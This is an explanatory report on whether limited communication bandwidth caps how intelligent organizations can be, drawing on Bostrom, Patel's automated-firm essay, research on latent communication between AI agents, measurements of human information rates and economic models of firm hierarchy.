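# Communication bandwidth as the limit on organizational intelligence, and whether AI workers would remove it

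## The claim and the terms it uses

Communication bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per unit of time, usually measured in bits per second. The main channels inside a company or a government are speech, meetings and documents, which are slow and lose detail. Some writers on artificial intelligence believe that these channels keep organizations from being much smarter than the people in them, and that a workforce of AI systems would escape this limit.

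An engineer might spend a month finding out why a payment service loses one transaction in ten thousand. By the end, the engineer knows which explanations failed and why, which log files are unreliable, and how far to trust the repair. The chief executive gets one page with the cause, the repair, the cost and a date. Even if the page is accurate and well written, it leaves out most of what the engineer would use if the fault came back in another form. A chief executive with forty such pages to read that week may take in only half of it.

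The argument from that page to a superhuman organization has four premises, and they need different evidence:

1. What chiefly limits groups of people is how little their members can tell one another.
2. AI workers can exchange far more than people can.
3. AI workers could make use of what they exchange.
4. Enough exchange turns a collective into one mind.

In this report, a collective is a group of agents, human or AI, that work together while each keeps its own information and makes its own decisions. A firm whose AI workers share a lot of information and use it well would be better informed, but it might still be a collective. It would become a unified mind only if its parts shared information and goals so fully that it acted as one agent. Whether it would also have a single consciousness is a separate question. If something other than communication holds groups of people back, such as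 conflicting interests, more bandwidth would change less than the argument implies.

The claim is about AI workers dealing with one another, not people with AI assistants. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, observes that a company where 10,000 people each have a powerful AI has 10,000 private accounts and no organizational advantage. Employees still share what their assistants have worked out through meetings or memos.

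### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward the idea that a group could become a mind. He defines superintelligences as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains, and he distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, roughly as people are smarter than elephants or chimpanzees.

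Companies come closest to the collective form, but they fall well short of Bostrom's threshold for it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, explains that a company can design every part of a smartphone because the work splits into human-sized pieces, but no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. Similarly, ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented general relativity in Einstein's place. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that a collective generally has more communication overhead between its parts than a single fast mind does.

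Bostrom's book lists communication as one limit on human groups, alongside the members' abilities and organizational distortions such as status games and concealed information. It does not treat communication as the chief limit, so its support for the argument's premise about people is too weak.

Bostrom is more direct about the step from a collective to a single mind. He imagines a planet, MegaEarth, with our communication technology and a million times our population. Its civilization would be a collective superintelligence, but a loosely integrated one. If its integration gradually increased, Bostrom writes, it might eventually become a "unified intellect", and in that way a collective superintelligence could turn into a quality superintelligence. This would matter in practice because he suspects that some problems have too many interdependencies to be solved in pieces and checked piece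 by piece, so a loose collective of any size would fail at them. But he describes unification only as a possibility and gives no measure of how much integration is enough. The researcher Richard Ngo's notion of a "collective AGI", built from many copies of one system, raises the same difficulty.

Bostrom's distinction still describes the disagreement. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that running more agents in parallel mainly increases speed, and that the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. On that view, a million agents would be a fast collective and might never become anything more.

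### Patel's automated firm

The fullest statement of the claim is *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast. The economics blog Marginal Revolution excerpted it in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* in January 2025. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Patel means descendants of today's language models that can do basically anything a person can. Every worker and manager in the company he imagines is an AGI.

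Once such a company has one AI equal to its best engineer, it can run a million copies with the same judgment and unwritten know-how. It can also copy whole teams that have worked well together, and it can copy its chief executive. Patel gives the example of Google's Sundar Pichai, who cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and answer every customer.

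Merging brings what the copies learn back to the centre. A chief executive today works from "filtered reports and dashboards", which are many summaries like the engineer's one page. Patel imagines a central AI executive, "mega-Sundar", that could instead learn from everything its copies have seen, much as Tesla's driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. The copies might send this knowledge as written summaries, as the numbers a model computes internally, or as direct edits to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has similarly compared passing sentences with sharing weights.

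The central AI also sends out specialists, which Patel calls distilled copies. Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce what another can do. The specialists pass back what they learn from their work. Extra copies are cheap, so the firm can spend heavily on computing for its most valuable decisions, and Patel suggests that $100 billion a year for the central executive might be worth it to Google. Owners could also duplicate an entire successful firm, which nobody can do with a firm made of people, so Patel expects automated firms to evolve much faster than human ones. He does not conclude that a single firm must take over the economy, because internal planning still needs an outside check, which profits and losses supply.

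Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and a firm that looks from outside like one intelligence. This picture contains all four premises, but the support for them is uneven. Patel mostly assumes that AI workers could use what they exchange, since a worker that can do anything a person can do can also learn on the job. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less productive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) still forecasts superintelligence by 2030.

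The promise of no miscommunication rests on an analogy with the layers inside a single neural network, which pass numbers to one another. Those layers learned to work together in the same training run, unlike two copies that have since specialized in different jobs, so experiments are needed to find out how well such copies would interpret each other's numbers. Patel also cautions in a footnote that firms may prefer to keep messages in discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought forces the sender to work out what matters in it.

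### What one copy can pass to another

An AI worker could do the engineer's job instead. It is a running copy of a language model, a program that reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At the end of the month, the company starts a second copy of the same model, B, to take over the work from the first copy, A.

The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A and B have the same weights, so B is as good at tracing software faults as A was on its first day. A's month of work has not changed the weights. They would change only if the company trained the model further, which is called fine-tuning.

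What A gained is in its context, the text and other input available to one running copy. Here that includes the log files, the test results and A's own notes. B starts without any of this. People who run AI agents for long stretches already have to deal with this gap. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports that the software founder Clement Pang has his system start a fresh agent before the old one's context gets so long that it has to be condensed. The old agent briefs the new one and then stops. Like a handover note between people, this briefing can leave things out. Missing context can also help. Pang has found that agents that review code without having seen the discussion behind it regularly spot an option that the original agent never considered.

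The internal state is the set of numbers that the model computes while processing its context. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods for exchanging these numbers between agents, defines the main kinds. A model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer outputs a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and also computes two other lists, a key and a value. To produce the next token, the model compares its current position with the stored keys to set the weight of each earlier token, then combines the values using those weights. The KV cache stores these keys and values. For a context of T tokens and a model of L layers, it holds 2 × T × L lists, so it grows as A reads more.

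Liu notes that teams of AI agents still typically communicate in text. One agent turns its internal state into tokens, one after another, and another processes the tokens to build its own internal state. Latent communication sends the internal state directly.

Liu's figures show why this attracts researchers. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, or 15 to 17 bits for vocabularies of about 33,000 to 131,000 tokens. The hidden state behind that choice can hold more than 40,000 bits. It can reflect the alternatives to the chosen word, their relative probabilities and the model's uncertainty, but a single token conveys almost none of this. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) takes telepathy as its inspiration for the same reason, and the survey *The Latent Space* (2026) calls language an "inherent bottleneck" between agents.

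The ratio overstates the case, however. Forty thousand bits is a capacity, and we can infer little from it about how much useful content is sent, while a text message can run to thousands of tokens. A's internal state also follows from its weights and context, so if B is a copy with the same weights and receives A's entire context, B can compute essentially the same state. Sending the state would then save B some processing but add no information. Most of the loss in the engineer's case comes from writing a summary, and an AI worker that hands over a one-page summary loses detail in the same way.

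### Four meanings of "bandwidth"

Writers on this subject use "bandwidth" to mean at least four things: transmission speed, loss of detail, absorption and delay. Fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

In the strict sense, bandwidth means transmission speed, the number of bits that pass through the channel each second. This is seldom the chief executive's problem, since the engineer could email the complete files within seconds. The missing failed explanations are a loss of detail. The engineer left them out when deciding what to put on the page, before sending anything.

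Absorption is the receiver's work of taking in a message and fitting it to what it already knows. Bostrom thought absorption was the real constraint on individual people. The retina can already transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and more data would do little for thought unless the brain could also make sense of it faster. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel uses "bandwidth" in much this sense. He writes that the human Pichai lacks the bandwidth to oversee everyone at Google, whereas the AI Pichai's bandwidth depends only on how many chips it runs on. More chips would let the AI Pichai read more. But if ten thousand copies of an executive read one report each, every copy has only one report in its context, and somebody still has to combine the contents.

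Delay is the time between a question and a usable answer. *Superintelligence 5* uses the retailer Target as an example. An employee can react as quickly as anyone could to try to stop a thief taking chewing gum, but the company's own thinking about theft went into procedures and incentives that may have taken months or years to set up.

Shortening the delay can make absorption harder. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, an interview with the OpenAI researcher, Patel (2026) compares this to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. Brown says many agents are used because nobody wants to wait three years for one agent to finish, but that this is less efficient because no single agent has all the context. On average,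 each agent accounted for 13 million of the 130 billion tokens.

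## How fast people can pass information to one another

Transmission speed is the kind of bandwidth researchers can measure most directly, and they have measured it for speech, typing, reading and memory. They measure information in bits. A message carries one bit if it settles which of two equally likely answers is correct, and each further bit doubles the number of answers it can decide between. The French research organization CNRS, in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), gives the example of guessing the next syllable in a sentence. If 32 syllables are equally likely, hearing the right one gives the listener 5 bits. If 256 are equally likely, it gives 8 bits.

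Some syllables are much more likely than others. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a syllable the listener was sure to hear carries none. The entropy of the source is the average number of bits per event, with each event weighted by its probability.

### Speech in 17 languages

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how fast speech conveys information in 17 languages from nine families. They recorded 170 native speakers reading aloud from translations of the same 15 short texts and counted the syllables per second. They used large collections of written text to estimate how many bits an average syllable carries in each language, given the syllable before it in the same word. Multiplying the two gives bits per second.

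Languages differ widely in how much information each syllable carries and how quickly people speak. A syllable carries 4.8 bits in Basque and 8.0 in Vietnamese, and the slowest reader averaged 4.3 syllables per second, compared with 9.1 for the fastest. But people speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information, so the overall information rate varies less. It averages 39 bits per second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

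The figure of 39 bits per second probably overstates how much a listener learns. Coupé and colleagues considered only the preceding syllable in the same word, so a syllable that the grammar or the topic makes obvious still counts as new information. Their speakers had also rehearsed the texts, and the researchers cut out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds, whereas people in a real conversation stop to think. Many employees of international firms also work in a second language, which slows them further. In recordings of English, French and Spanish, *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* found that second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and needed more of them for the same text.

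### Ten bits per second

The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, arrive at a lower figure for human behaviour in general. They ask how many different actions a person could take in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. When a typist copies a manuscript, for example, they ignore how hard each key is hit because it doesn't change the text. An expert typing 120 words per minute strikes about ten keys per second. A letter drawn at random from the alphabet would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that an average character carries only about 1, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that at this rate the typist's next second of typing could be any of about 1,000 different strings of letters.

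Most people are slower than that. The New York Times (2024) cites a study of 168,000 volunteers who typed 51 words per minute on average, or about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic.

Zheng and Meister collected estimates for many other tasks, including these:

| Task | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words per minute | 10 |
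| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Listening to English | 160 words per minute | 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | one of about 2²²⁶ orders in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | 7 to 9 letters per glance | 28–45 |

The figure of about 10 bits per second summarizes a fairly wide range, and several of these performances are world records. The differences within that range are small compared with the rate at which the senses take in information. One light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit 1.6 billion. People act on roughly one bit in every hundred million that their senses gather.

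The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit applies only to deliberate thought. They argue in a published comment, summarized in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that describing the position of 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions each, takes about 465 bits per second. That figure is too high as a measure of control because it treats every joint as independent and every position as unrelated to the one before.

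The objection barely changes the estimate for office work, which is mostly deliberate thought and language. Sauerbrei told The New York Times that for conscious tasks the argument behind the estimate is "pretty airtight". The objection matters more for manual skills. A surgeon's hands make continuous corrections that the surgeon could not put into words at any speed, so a trainee has to learn them by practice.

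### An hour in a meeting

At 39 bits per second, an hour of continuous speech carries 140,400 bits, or about 17.5 kilobytes, which is less than a small photograph. At 13 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's figure for following spoken English, it would carry about 6 kilobytes. Four of a language model's hidden states could in theory hold the larger amount.

Putting eight people in the meeting does not raise the total, because only one of them speaks at a time. If they share the hour equally, each speaks for seven and a half minutes and contributes about 2.2 kilobytes, while the company pays for eight hours of work. A ninth participant would add another paid hour and leave everyone else less time to speak. Each sentence reaches seven listeners at once, so a meeting is a good way to announce something they all need, but a poor way to pool what eight people separately know.

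The eight people could split into four pairs, which would produce four times as much speech, but each person would then hear only one colleague. They would need 28 conversations, in seven rounds of four, for everyone to talk privately with everyone else. Talking all at once wouldn't help either. The ear handles many frequencies in parallel, but as Zheng and Meister note, a guest at a noisy party follows only one speaker, and the brain selects that speaker before it divides the sound into words.

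Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if a person could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A company with 1,000 employees has roughly 1,000 trains of thought, but each employee can learn about the others' only slowly. Zheng and Meister estimate that a listener takes in about 13 bits per second and that a colleague's deliberate activity amounts to about 10. A manager who did nothing but listen could therefore follow roughly one colleague in full. Most of what colleagues do is not worth reporting, but the rest has to reach the manager as a summary. Some economic models of the firm start from this shortage of managers' time.

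Reading is faster than listening, at about 238 words per minute for non-fiction, according to Xie and Alanwar. At 500 words a page, the chief executive could read all forty one-page reports in an hour and a half. If half of their content still fails to register, absorption is a better explanation than reading speed. Reading speed would become the limit if the forty engineers sent their complete notes, which at 300 pages each would take about 420 hours to read, or more than ten working weeks.

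### What a short message can call up

Bits measure how far a message narrows down the possibilities. They are a poor guide to what the listener can do afterwards, which depends on what the listener already knows. In Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰). In general, picking one of N equally likely items that both people know takes log₂ N bits, whether the item is as simple as a teaspoon or as complex as the French Revolution.

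Suppose the engineer tells a colleague, "It's the March fault again." At one bit per character, the sentence carries fewer than 30 bits. If the colleague worked on the March fault, it reminds them of weeks of shared experience, including which logs were unreliable and which repair failed. A new employee would learn almost nothing from it.

Xie and Alanwar describe language as a codebook, a lookup table that speaker and listener share. A word is an index into the table, and the content is already in the listener's head. Pairs of people build up private entries as they work together. In one experiment Xie and Alanwar cite, partners described the same abstract figure to each other over repeated rounds. They began with a long description of someone skating with both arms stretched out in front and ended with "the ice skater". In similar experiments with drawings, people outside the pair could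 not read the signs the partners had settled on. A team that has worked together for years can therefore say a great deal in a few words, but mostly to its own members.

Two people never attach exactly the same meanings to their words. For common nouns such as "penguin", researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared their own. The recipient can therefore misunderstand a short message without either side noticing.

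A more serious limit for an organization is that an index can only point to something the listener already has. The engineer's month of work was valuable because it turned up things nobody else in the company knew, and the engineer has to spell those out. Shared vocabulary shortens the explanation, but it helps least with the newest findings.

Researchers can lose a lot of information when they write up their work as a scientific paper. They turn a branching search into a single story and leave out the failed experiments, which suits a reader with little time. Xie and Alanwar report tests of a package for AI agents that keeps the record of the search and the raw evidence. Accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4% with papers to 93.7% with the packages. Success in reproducing the results rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%, so missing detail was only part of what made reproduction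 hard.

### Is the narrow point the mouth or the mind?

A direct connection to the brain could make human communication much faster if speaking and typing are what slow people down. Elon Musk has given this as the purpose of his brain-implant company, Neuralink. A direct connection would help far less if the limit is how fast people think.

Expert typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. Their fingers and the keyboard are the same as before, but they can no longer predict the text.

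In blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, competitors study the cube before they start turning it. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and spent the rest turning it. Zheng and Meister argue that if the hands were the main obstacle, the turning should have taken far longer than the looking. But the competitor also had to memorize the cube, so memory might have been the limit. Zheng and Meister respond with the card record, where the player had to remember the deck for five minutes and still took it in at 18 bits per second. This makes it unlikely that how long people must remember the information matters much, but it does not rule out that they can perceive or think faster than they can memorize.

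Evidence from speech supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. People produce fewer syllables per second in languages whose syllables carry more information. If the mouth alone set the limit, speakers of Vietnamese could produce syllables as quickly as speakers of Basque and convey much more per second. Coupé and colleagues suggest that speakers slow down because rare and complex syllables take more effort to plan and pronounce, and because a fast stream of them could overwhelm the listener. Reading doesn't involve the mouth, yet people who skim at 700 words per minute still understand less of the text.

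Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, found indirect evidence of such a limit in the structure of language. They measured how much information the earlier part of a message shares with what comes next, which is roughly how much someone processing the message in order has to keep in mind. In simulations, codes that kept this quantity low broke messages into units resembling words and phrases. Real languages also score lower on this measure than artificial alternatives. These results show that language fits a mental limit, but they don't measure that limit.

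Brain implants would be the most direct test, but so far they have not been faster than typing. The systems Zheng and Meister review include one from 2021 that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one from 2023 that decoded attempted speech at 62 words per minute, about half the speed of an expert typist. Both were built for people with paralysis, for whom even these rates can be a great improvement.

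Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that adding electrodes will bring diminishing returns. More electrodes give a clearer recording, which reduces errors and shortens the path from an intention to an action. But the person still has to form the intention, and that step may not speed up. A richer recording also picks up words that the person considered and rejected, or merely read, so the person has to confirm which ones to send. Zheng and Meister similarly predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would be enough.

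Jiang concedes that it is not settled whether the mind is the bottleneck. The case is good for deliberate choices and for language, but all existing measurements rely on some form of output from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain.

Xie and Alanwar emphasize that no two brains share a memory, so everything one person learns from another has to pass through a channel. This limit is separate from the speed of thought. Very fast thinkers with separate memories would still need a common code, and so would AI workers that are copies of one model but have different contexts, however fast they read and write.

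## How communication costs shape a human organization

A firm can do little to make its employees listen or read faster, but it can decide who needs to talk to whom. Economists have modeled firms whose employees have limited time and attention, and have worked out which structure works best. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) surveys this work. In the models described here, everyone in the firm wants the same thing, so every loss comes from the effort of talking, writing, reading and thinking.

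A new manager often arrives knowing nothing about the business, and other employees have to spend time informing them. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1996) point out that if transmitting information were the only cost, hiring such a person could only add to it. They explain that even firms with slow communication hire managers because managers process information, which means turning data into decisions. One person could do almost all of this work given enough time, but the decisions would come too late.

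### Combining reports

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), Radner treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judges an organization by how many managers it employs and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it.

Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, set out Radner's fastest arrangement step by step. A firm has N reports and P managers. In one unit of time, a manager can take one report from the inbox and combine it with the result so far. Combining might mean adding a sales figure to a running total, or comparing two investment proposals and keeping the better one. The order and grouping must make no difference to the answer, because otherwise the managers could not divide the work freely. They proceed as follows:

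1. The managers share the reports equally, and each reduces a pile of N/P reports to one result. This takes N/P units of time.
2. They form pairs. One manager in each pair hands over a result and stops, and the other combines it with their own. This takes one unit and halves the number of results.
3. The remaining managers pair up again until only one result is left, which takes log₂ P rounds in all.

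The total delay is N/P + log₂ P. This formula is exact when P is a power of 2 and divides N. Otherwise, the delay has to be rounded up slightly.

One manager needs 1,000 units of time to combine 1,000 reports. A hundred managers need 17 units: 10 for their own piles, then seven rounds of combining results in pairs, which reduce the 100 results to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. A thousand managers would still need 11 units. The first 99 extra managers save 983 units, and the next 900 save only 6. Van Zandt and Radner note that the time needed to add up n numbers grows at least as fast as log n, however many managers there are.

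The managers spend all 17 units of this delay reading and combining information, and results pass from one manager to the next instantly. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, find the same kind of delay in a model where all managers have instant access to all the data. A faster channel would not shorten the delay in either case.

The delay depends heavily on the organization's structure. If the same 100 managers formed a flat organization, with 99 of them reporting to one boss, the delay would be N/(P−1) + P−1, or about 110 units. The boss would spend 99 of those units going through the subordinates' results. In the fastest arrangement, the top manager starts by working through raw reports like everyone else, then receives results from only seven colleagues, who have combined different numbers of reports.

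Sharing the work can also improve the decision. In Schulte and Grüner's model, managers sometimes pick the worse of two proposals. If that happens in 1% of comparisons, then by their formula a single manager would find the best of 1,000 proposals only about 10% of the time, because a proposal considered early has to win hundreds of comparisons. A hundred managers in the fastest arrangement would find it about 88% of the time, because no proposal goes through more than 16 comparisons.

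Extra managers add less work than their number suggests. The 100 managers carry out 1,099 operations, compared with 1,000 for the single manager, because they also read 99 of one another's results. Most of them finish early and can do something else. Meagher and Van Zandt (1998), in *Managerial costs for one-shot decentralized information processing*, therefore argue for counting the time managers are busy instead of the number of managers. Radner's conditions for an efficient organization hold under either measure.

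The delay does harm because the world changes while the managers are working. Meagher and colleagues study a firm that has to estimate something like current demand from n imperfect observations. If each observation has an error variance of E, demand shifts by a variance of V each period, and combining the observations takes d periods, then a firm that makes a new estimate every period has an average squared error of

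E/n + dV.

More observations reduce the first term but lengthen the delay, which increases the second. If d is log₂ n, the best number of observations is about 0.69 × E/V. A firm in a stable market, where V is a thousandth of E, should combine about 690 observations. If V is a tenth of E, it should combine about 7 and act quickly. These figures assume that managers cost nothing. If the firm has to pay them, it should keep a small staff in a very stable market as well as in a fast-changing one, because a few observations are enough to keep up when little changes. Administrations should then be largest in markets that change at a moderate pace.

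In a fast-changing market, a subordinate's summary can be less useful than a single fresh observation. Van Zandt and Radner give an example in which one manager should make each decision alone, even though additional managers are free, because time spent on a subordinate's report is time taken away from fresh data. They compare this choice to reading today's newspaper instead of listening to a summary of the past five days' news.

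Van Zandt and Radner use the same delay to examine why firms do not grow without limit. In principle, a large firm could always copy the methods of several small ones and be at least as efficient. But if its units dealt with one another only as independent firms do, it would hardly be one firm. If headquarters coordinated them, it would have to combine their information, which takes longer as the firm grows. In Van Zandt and Radner's model, the advantages of size can rise or fall depending on the statistical assumptions, but they are more likely to fall when processing information takes time. These results do not settle whether the delay limits the size of real firms.

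### Absorbing reports

Radner's unit of time covers both taking in a report and combining it with what the manager already has. In *The Firm as a Communication Network*, Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) treat the time recipients need to absorb new information as the main burden of communication. People absorb information faster if they specialize in one type of it.

Bolton and Dewatripont conclude that it is efficient for several people to work together in a firm when the gains from specialization exceed the cost of communication. Suppose a manager has 40 reports to read, half about payments and half about deliveries, and needs 30 minutes for each, or 20 hours in all. Two specialists who need only 20 minutes per report would take a little over 13 hours between them, but one would then have to absorb what the other had found. If that takes five hours, the firm still saves more than an hour and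 a half, but if it takes eight, one generalist would be better.

They also find that efficient networks are centralized, and that people delegate to subordinates only when overloaded. Delegating creates another message that somebody has to absorb, so a manager with time to spare has no reason to delegate.

The shape of the hierarchy depends on whether the firm has one problem to solve or a steady stream of them. Radner's fastest arrangement suits a single problem. Bolton and Dewatripont assume that new information keeps arriving and look for the organization that can handle the most. Garicano and Prat compare the two using batches of four reports, where reading either a report or a colleague's result takes one unit of time:

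| Arrangement | Delay before a decision | Total working time | Time between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager reads all four reports | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two managers read two reports each, then one reads the other's result | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two managers read two reports each, and a third reads both results | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The second arrangement gives the quickest answer. The third is slower for any one batch and takes the most work, but it can accept a new batch every two units of time because nobody has more than two things to read. It also looks much more like an ordinary company. On this account, the chief executive sees only summaries because the company could not otherwise keep up with incoming information.

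Faster delivery changes nothing in this model either, because a message takes the same time to read however quickly it arrives. If people absorbed information faster, specialists could use one another's results in less time, so the firm could divide its work more finely. But each manager could also handle more before becoming overloaded, and would have less reason to delegate.

### Passing hard problems up

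Reports flow upwards in the models of Radner and of Bolton and Dewatripont. In Garicano's 2000 model, employees send questions up and managers send answers down. Production workers learn to solve common problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a manager who has learned to solve rarer ones.

This arrangement is useful when nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem. Much knowledge is tacit, meaning hard to write down, and a worker often recognizes a hard problem only after failing to solve it. If workers could identify the kind of problem at the start, they could send it straight to the right specialist, as a patient with a toothache goes to a dentist.

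The number of workers one manager can support, known as the span of control, follows from the manager's time. Take the time a worker spends on one problem as the unit. Let z be the amount each worker has learned, and F(z) the share of problems a worker with that knowledge can solve. In one unit of time, n workers meet n problems and pass up n(1 − F(z)) of them. Each question takes up h units of the manager's time, whether or not the manager turns out to know the answer. A fully occupied manager therefore has

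n × h × (1 − F(z)) = 1, which gives n = 1/(h(1 − F(z))).

If workers pass up 10% of problems and each question takes half as long as a problem (h = 0.5), one manager can support 20 workers. If questions take a tenth of that time (h = 0.05), the manager can support 200.

Managers of larger teams should also learn to solve rarer problems. For someone working alone, a type of problem is worth learning to solve only if it comes up often enough to justify the effort. A manager with 20 workers meets the problems of all 20, so problems that are 20 times rarer are worth learning to solve. Garicano and Prat quote Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, who wrote of his job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but it is on exceptions".

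Workers, on the other hand, learn less when questions take less of the manager's time. Suppose the manager's time is worth $200 an hour, one type of fault comes up ten times a year, and training a worker to handle it costs $500 a year. If each question takes the manager half an hour, training saves $1,000 of the manager's time a year, so it is worthwhile. If each question takes three minutes, training saves only $100, so the worker should keep asking. A manager's hour may become more valuable when it serves more people, but in Garicano's model this does not reverse the effect.

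The figure of 200 workers is too high because it assumes that they still pass only 10% of their problems to the manager. If they learned less and passed on 40%, the manager could support only 50. Workers would use much of the gain from easier communication to ask more questions.

Garicano and Prat distinguish between two kinds of information technology. Databases and similar tools make knowledge easier to acquire, so workers can solve more problems themselves and managers intervene less. Better communication technology makes workers depend more on the people above them, contrary to the common belief that information technology flattens organizations and gives junior employees more freedom. Both kinds increase what the organization as a whole knows, and both generally let it grow. Garicano and Prat report that Bloom and colleagues found evidence consistent with this account in 2009, using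 data on individual plants in several countries.

### Adapting without confusing everyone else

An employee who finds a better way to do a job may cause trouble for colleagues whose work depends on it, a problem Dessein and Santos modelled in 2006. For example, if the engineer who repairs the payment service changes how it stores transactions, billing, fraud checks and monthly accounts all have to change too. If the people responsible for them miss the message, they will carry on as before.

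In the model, as Garicano and Prat present it, a firm has n tasks and each employee handles t of them. Employees can see the local conditions that affect their own tasks, such as the cause of the fault, and try to tell everyone else. Each message gets through with probability p, and the sender does not find out whether it did. Let A be the importance of adapting each task to its local conditions and C the importance of keeping the other tasks in step with it. Out of caution, the employee makes only a fraction of the change that local conditions call for:

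A / (A + C(n − t)(1 − p)).

An organization might have 12 tasks, two per employee, with adaptation and coordination equally important. If messages get through 90% of the time, each employee makes half of the change they ought to make. That fraction falls to 17% if half of messages get through, and rises to 91% if 99% do. Unreliable communication therefore makes an organization rigid even when its employees know exactly what they ought to do.

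A firm can also reduce the need for messages by giving people broader jobs. With six tasks per employee and 90% of messages getting through, the employee makes 63% of the change, because the same person does more of the tasks that have to fit together. But the firm loses some of the benefits of specialization. Dessein and Santos find that broader jobs are worthwhile when adaptation is important and local conditions are hard to predict.

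Garicano and Prat therefore describe two kinds of organization. One has narrow jobs, little communication and fixed routines. The other has broad jobs, invests in communication and adapts a great deal. In this model, better communication and broader jobs often go together, although one might expect better communication to let people specialize. This holds only up to a point. In the formula, the coordination advantage of a slightly broader job is greatest when employees make half of the change, and it shrinks as messages become more reliable than that. If every message got through, narrow jobs would cause no coordination problems.

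Firms can also limit the need for communication by choosing carefully which units to put in the same division. In a 1980 model, Crémer found that a firm should group its units so that dealings between divisions are as predictable as possible. For example, two departments that exchange the same quantity of parts every week can be in different divisions because they can agree on the quantity once a year, but departments whose demands on each other keep changing unpredictably should be in the same one.

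### Specialized codes

Colleagues who have worked together for years can refer to weeks of shared experience in a few words, but outsiders cannot follow them. Crémer, Garicano and Prat modelled this in 2007 as a firm's choice of internal language, or code. Such codes include technical vocabulary, and Garicano and Prat extend the idea to accounting systems and company databases.

A code in this model divides the problems a unit might face into groups and gives each group a word. A salesman hears a customer's problem and tells an engineer the word for its group, and the engineer then works out which problem in the group the customer has. The broader the word, the longer this diagnosis takes. Since people can learn only a limited number of words, a good code has narrow words for common problems and broad words for rare ones.

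But different units have different common problems. Garicano and Prat give a simplified example with two words and problems spread along a line from 0 to 1. Suppose that problems become steadily more frequent towards the upper end in one unit and towards the lower end in the other. By their formula, the first unit should use one word for the lower 61% of the range, where problems are rarer, and another for the upper 39%. The average message then covers 0.47 of the range. The second unit should use the mirror image of this code. If the two units share a code, the best they can do is split the range in half, so the average message covers 0.5.

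In this case a specialized code reduces diagnosis work by only about 6%. But if the two units use different codes, the firm loses a sale when one unit has two customers and the other has none. Each engineer can serve only one customer, and the busy unit's salesman cannot explain the second customer's problem to the idle engineer.

Which code is better depends on how often this happens and how expensive diagnosis is. If a solved problem earns the firm 1 and diagnosis costs 1.5 times the breadth of the word, then under Garicano and Prat's formulas, a shared code is better when each unit's chance of having two customers at once is above about 34%. If diagnosis costs only 1.1 times the breadth, the threshold falls to about 23%. Firms should therefore move towards a common language as imprecise messages become cheaper to deal with.

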